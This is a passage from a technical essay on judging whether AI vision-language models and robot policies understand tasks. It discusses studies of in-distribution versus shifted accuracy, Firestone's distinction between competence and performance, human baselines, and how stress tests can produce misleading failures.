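Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the relation can even reverse. They retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks many times, varying the seed and training length. Within nearly every network, beyond some point, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on data from the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only one training length, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations to some extent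 on four of five other datasets. In such cases, a team that selects models by ordinary accuracy will discard the ones that do best on new data.

They link each pattern to a likely cause. The robot results in the last column are included only as parallels, because two or three policies can't establish a pattern.

| Pattern across models | Likely cause | Parallel among robot policies |
|---|---|---|
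| Scores rise together | Mild shift | π0.5 leads the reasoning model on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus |
| Same ordinary score, different shifted scores | Underspecification | π0.5 and APT score about 97% and 96% on LIBERO, but 1% and 28% on changed tasks |
| Every shifted score is low | Severe shift | OpenVLA and π0 both score 0% on changed tasks |
| Shifted scores fall as ordinary scores rise | The shortcut helps on one test and hurts on the other | π0.5 leads the reasoning model on LIBERO and trails far behind on changed tasks |

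In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out the conditions under which a shift reliably exposes a shortcut. They show that under those conditions, the strong positive relation between models' accuracy before and after the shift should disappear. Most popular domain generalization benchmarks still show this relation, so they probably don't test for shortcuts. By this reasoning, LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks are a better test for shortcuts than most of LIBERO-Plus.

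A positive relation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets may also come from mixing different kinds of item. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of items on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the set. Such a search can find groups by chance, but that is less likely when the groups are this large and, as they report, the items in them are related in meaning.

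#### Evidence from vision-language models

Most of this work studies image classifiers, and there is less evidence for vision-language models. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight models on three benchmarks. When two models' ordinary accuracy was within one point, the model whose intermediate steps better matched the visual evidence lost 4% to 7% less accuracy under a distribution shift. Across all 24 results, the correlation between how well a model's steps matched the evidence and the share of its accuracy it kept was 0.83.

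So ordinary accuracy missed something important, much as underspecification would predict. The paper calls the relation a "behavioral law", which is too strong for eight models. It gives a 95% range of 0.76 to 0.91, but the usual formula gives a wider range of 0.64 to 0.92, even if all 24 results are treated as independent. They aren't fully independent, because each model contributed three of them.

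In *OODBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.7% on ordinary items, 74.9% on the easier of two shifted sets, and 58.9% on the harder one. With written reasoning, its score fell by 16 points on the ordinary items and by 12 on the easier shifted set. For a Gemini model, written reasoning lowered the score on the easier shifted set from 77.3% to 68.6% but raised it on the harder one from 57.0% to 68.9%. The same change can evidently help with one shift and hurt with another, so performance on shifted items can't be treated as a single quantity.

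It is also hard to say which test data counts as shifted for a model trained on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* points out that the training data may already contain the supposedly unfamiliar styles. Its remedy is to build training sets without those styles. This is feasible for a research model, but outsiders can't do it for GPT-6 Astra.

### From "it failed" to "it does not understand"

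Suppose a policy scores 97% on LIBERO and then reaches for the empty spot where the bowl used to be. It has failed the stress test. To conclude that it doesn't understand picking up a bowl, we need four premises:

1. The change leaves the task the same, or alters it in a way that is clear.
2. The model could perceive the new version and carry it out.
3. People cope with the same change.
4. The failure does not come from a shortcut or flaw in the stress test.

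All four look fairly safe for the moved bowl, at least when its new place is within easy reach, but for many other tests in the literature at least one is doubtful.

### Is it still the same task?

Some stress-test changes make the instruction unclear, as when BeTTER asked for a lemon that wasn't there. If testers recolour a black bowl and still ask for the black bowl, a model that pauses may be following the wording more closely than one that proceeds.

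A deeper objection is that demonstrations never fully determine the task. If "red" always goes with the lower object in training, a policy that learns "down" is consistent with the data. On this view, the tester has switched tasks and blames the policy for continuing with the first one.

As with the burger habit, the policies' earlier training on images and language weakens this defence. But the objection does show that the failure involves both what the policy learned from the new demonstrations and how it combines them with old knowledge.

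### Could the model see it and do it?

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A failure shows a lack of competence only if no outside constraint caused it.

Babies stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They apparently know that things fall, and drop their toys merely because they have poor control of their hands. Working around a physical limitation can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer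 to conclude that the competence for grammar is itself missing.

Like the babies' dropped toys, several failures in this field seem to come at least partly from the test. Guided masking revealed some knowledge of verbs that the matching test had missed, and Claude Opus 5 got the reversed butterfly right once it could look again. Other failures persist even when the test is adjusted, as Nim's did. Although BeTTER kept the movements familiar, π0.5 almost never packed fries and then a drink.

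Testers often check this premise one part at a time, by showing that a model can recognise the object and that the arm can reach it. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) shows why these separate checks may not be enough. A typical vision-language model joins an image network to a language model through a trained connector. In the paper's example, the image network can recognise a zebra and the language model has learned what a zebra is, but the combined model fails on zebras if the connector was never trained on pictures of zebras paired with text.

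Firestone's distinction between lacking competence and being kept from showing it doesn't clearly classify a model whose knowledge is in two places that don't connect. But *consolidated* understanding requires one connected body of knowledge that serves across tasks, so a model with a missing connection lacks it, however much knowledge each part holds. A weak gripper is different because it prevents a policy from acting on knowledge that may be well connected.

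Retraining results are also hard to interpret, because new training can create an ability as well as uncover one. Firestone describes image networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but relied on shape after training on pictures in which texture was useless. He concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but their earlier training had never required it. Similarly, π0.5 failed nearly all of LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks but usually picked the right object after training on scenes with randomly chosen targets. These results show that the design of the network allows the skill, but leave open whether the earlier version had it.

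### Would people manage?

Human scores are meant to show that a test is possible and that its answers make sense. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's performance much more carefully than the human's. It calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation". For instance, people often mistake reversed clips for normal ones, so a model that does the same may be making a typical human error.

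The human samples are often poor as well. ActionBench tested only the researchers themselves, and one navigation study used a single tester. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that claims about machines need human measurements of the same quality.

Firestone would also test people under the machine's constraints. Image networks that must choose a label from a fixed list confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as objects such as a crossword puzzle. These answers look absurd, but when people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The equivalent for TimeBlind would be to give people the eight or nine still frames that the models received. They would probably still do well, but perhaps score below 98%.

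The difference in experience is harder to even out. An adult who reaches for a bowl in a new place has spent decades reaching for things in new places, while a LIBERO policy has 50 demonstrations per task in which the bowl's starting position barely changes. Human success still shows that the scene and the instruction contain enough information to do the task correctly, so the test is fair in the narrow sense that the premise needs. But it doesn't show that anyone who understood those 50 demonstrations would pass.

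### Can the stress test mislead?

A shortcut usually makes a stress test too easy, which casts doubt on models that pass, as with the inverted guesses on VQA-CP. But a stress test can also produce artificial failures, and VQA-CP did that too.

Suppose a model can see the answer clearly in 60% of the pictures. In the other 40% it falls back on the most likely answer given its training, which is what a sensible person would do. In the 2020 paper, guesses based on the training frequencies were right on about 70% of ordinary yes-or-no questions and 26% of the shifted ones. The model would therefore score

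$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 88\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.26 \approx 70\%.$$

The model's score falls 18 points, although its visual perception is unchanged. The drop shows only that the model relies on prior expectations when its predictions are uncertain, and that the testers reversed which answers were likely.

The same problem affects reversed videos and other tests built on unlikely events. Testers can check for it by making the evidence clearer, with more frames or a closer view. A model's expectations are a real fault only if they still override the evidence when it is clear.

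Wrong answer keys, like those that Claude Opus 5 found among the first Video-Index questions, produce failures more directly.

### When only the result counts

Someone deciding whether to put a robot in a kitchen may not care why it fails. The pan gets knocked over whether the error was in interpreting the word "pan" or in judging the distance. Firestone notes that comparing minds is separate from the engineering goal of building such machines, and his advice can mislead a buyer. He says that testers, in fairness to a model, should remove constraints that hide its knowledge, such as blurred images or a short time limit. But a robot in a kitchen has to work under those constraints. GPT-6 Astra may have the knowledge to walk a robot across a room, but Galbot's tests showed that it reasons far too slowly to do so in real time.

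A deployed system should be judged on its performance under realistic conditions, so a failed stress test counts in full if the system will face the change being tested. Some striking failures hardly matter in practice. For example, a robot that always works in one fixed cell may never encounter a bowl that has been moved.

The cause of a failure also matters for repairing the system and predicting where it will fail next. If a policy fails because a camera is badly placed, moving the camera should fix it, but a policy that treats "red" as "down" will go wrong in every new layout. Engineers can often identify the kind of fault by relaxing one constraint at a time. They can add a wrist camera, then a record of completed steps, then more varied demonstrations, and check after each change whether the failure goes away.
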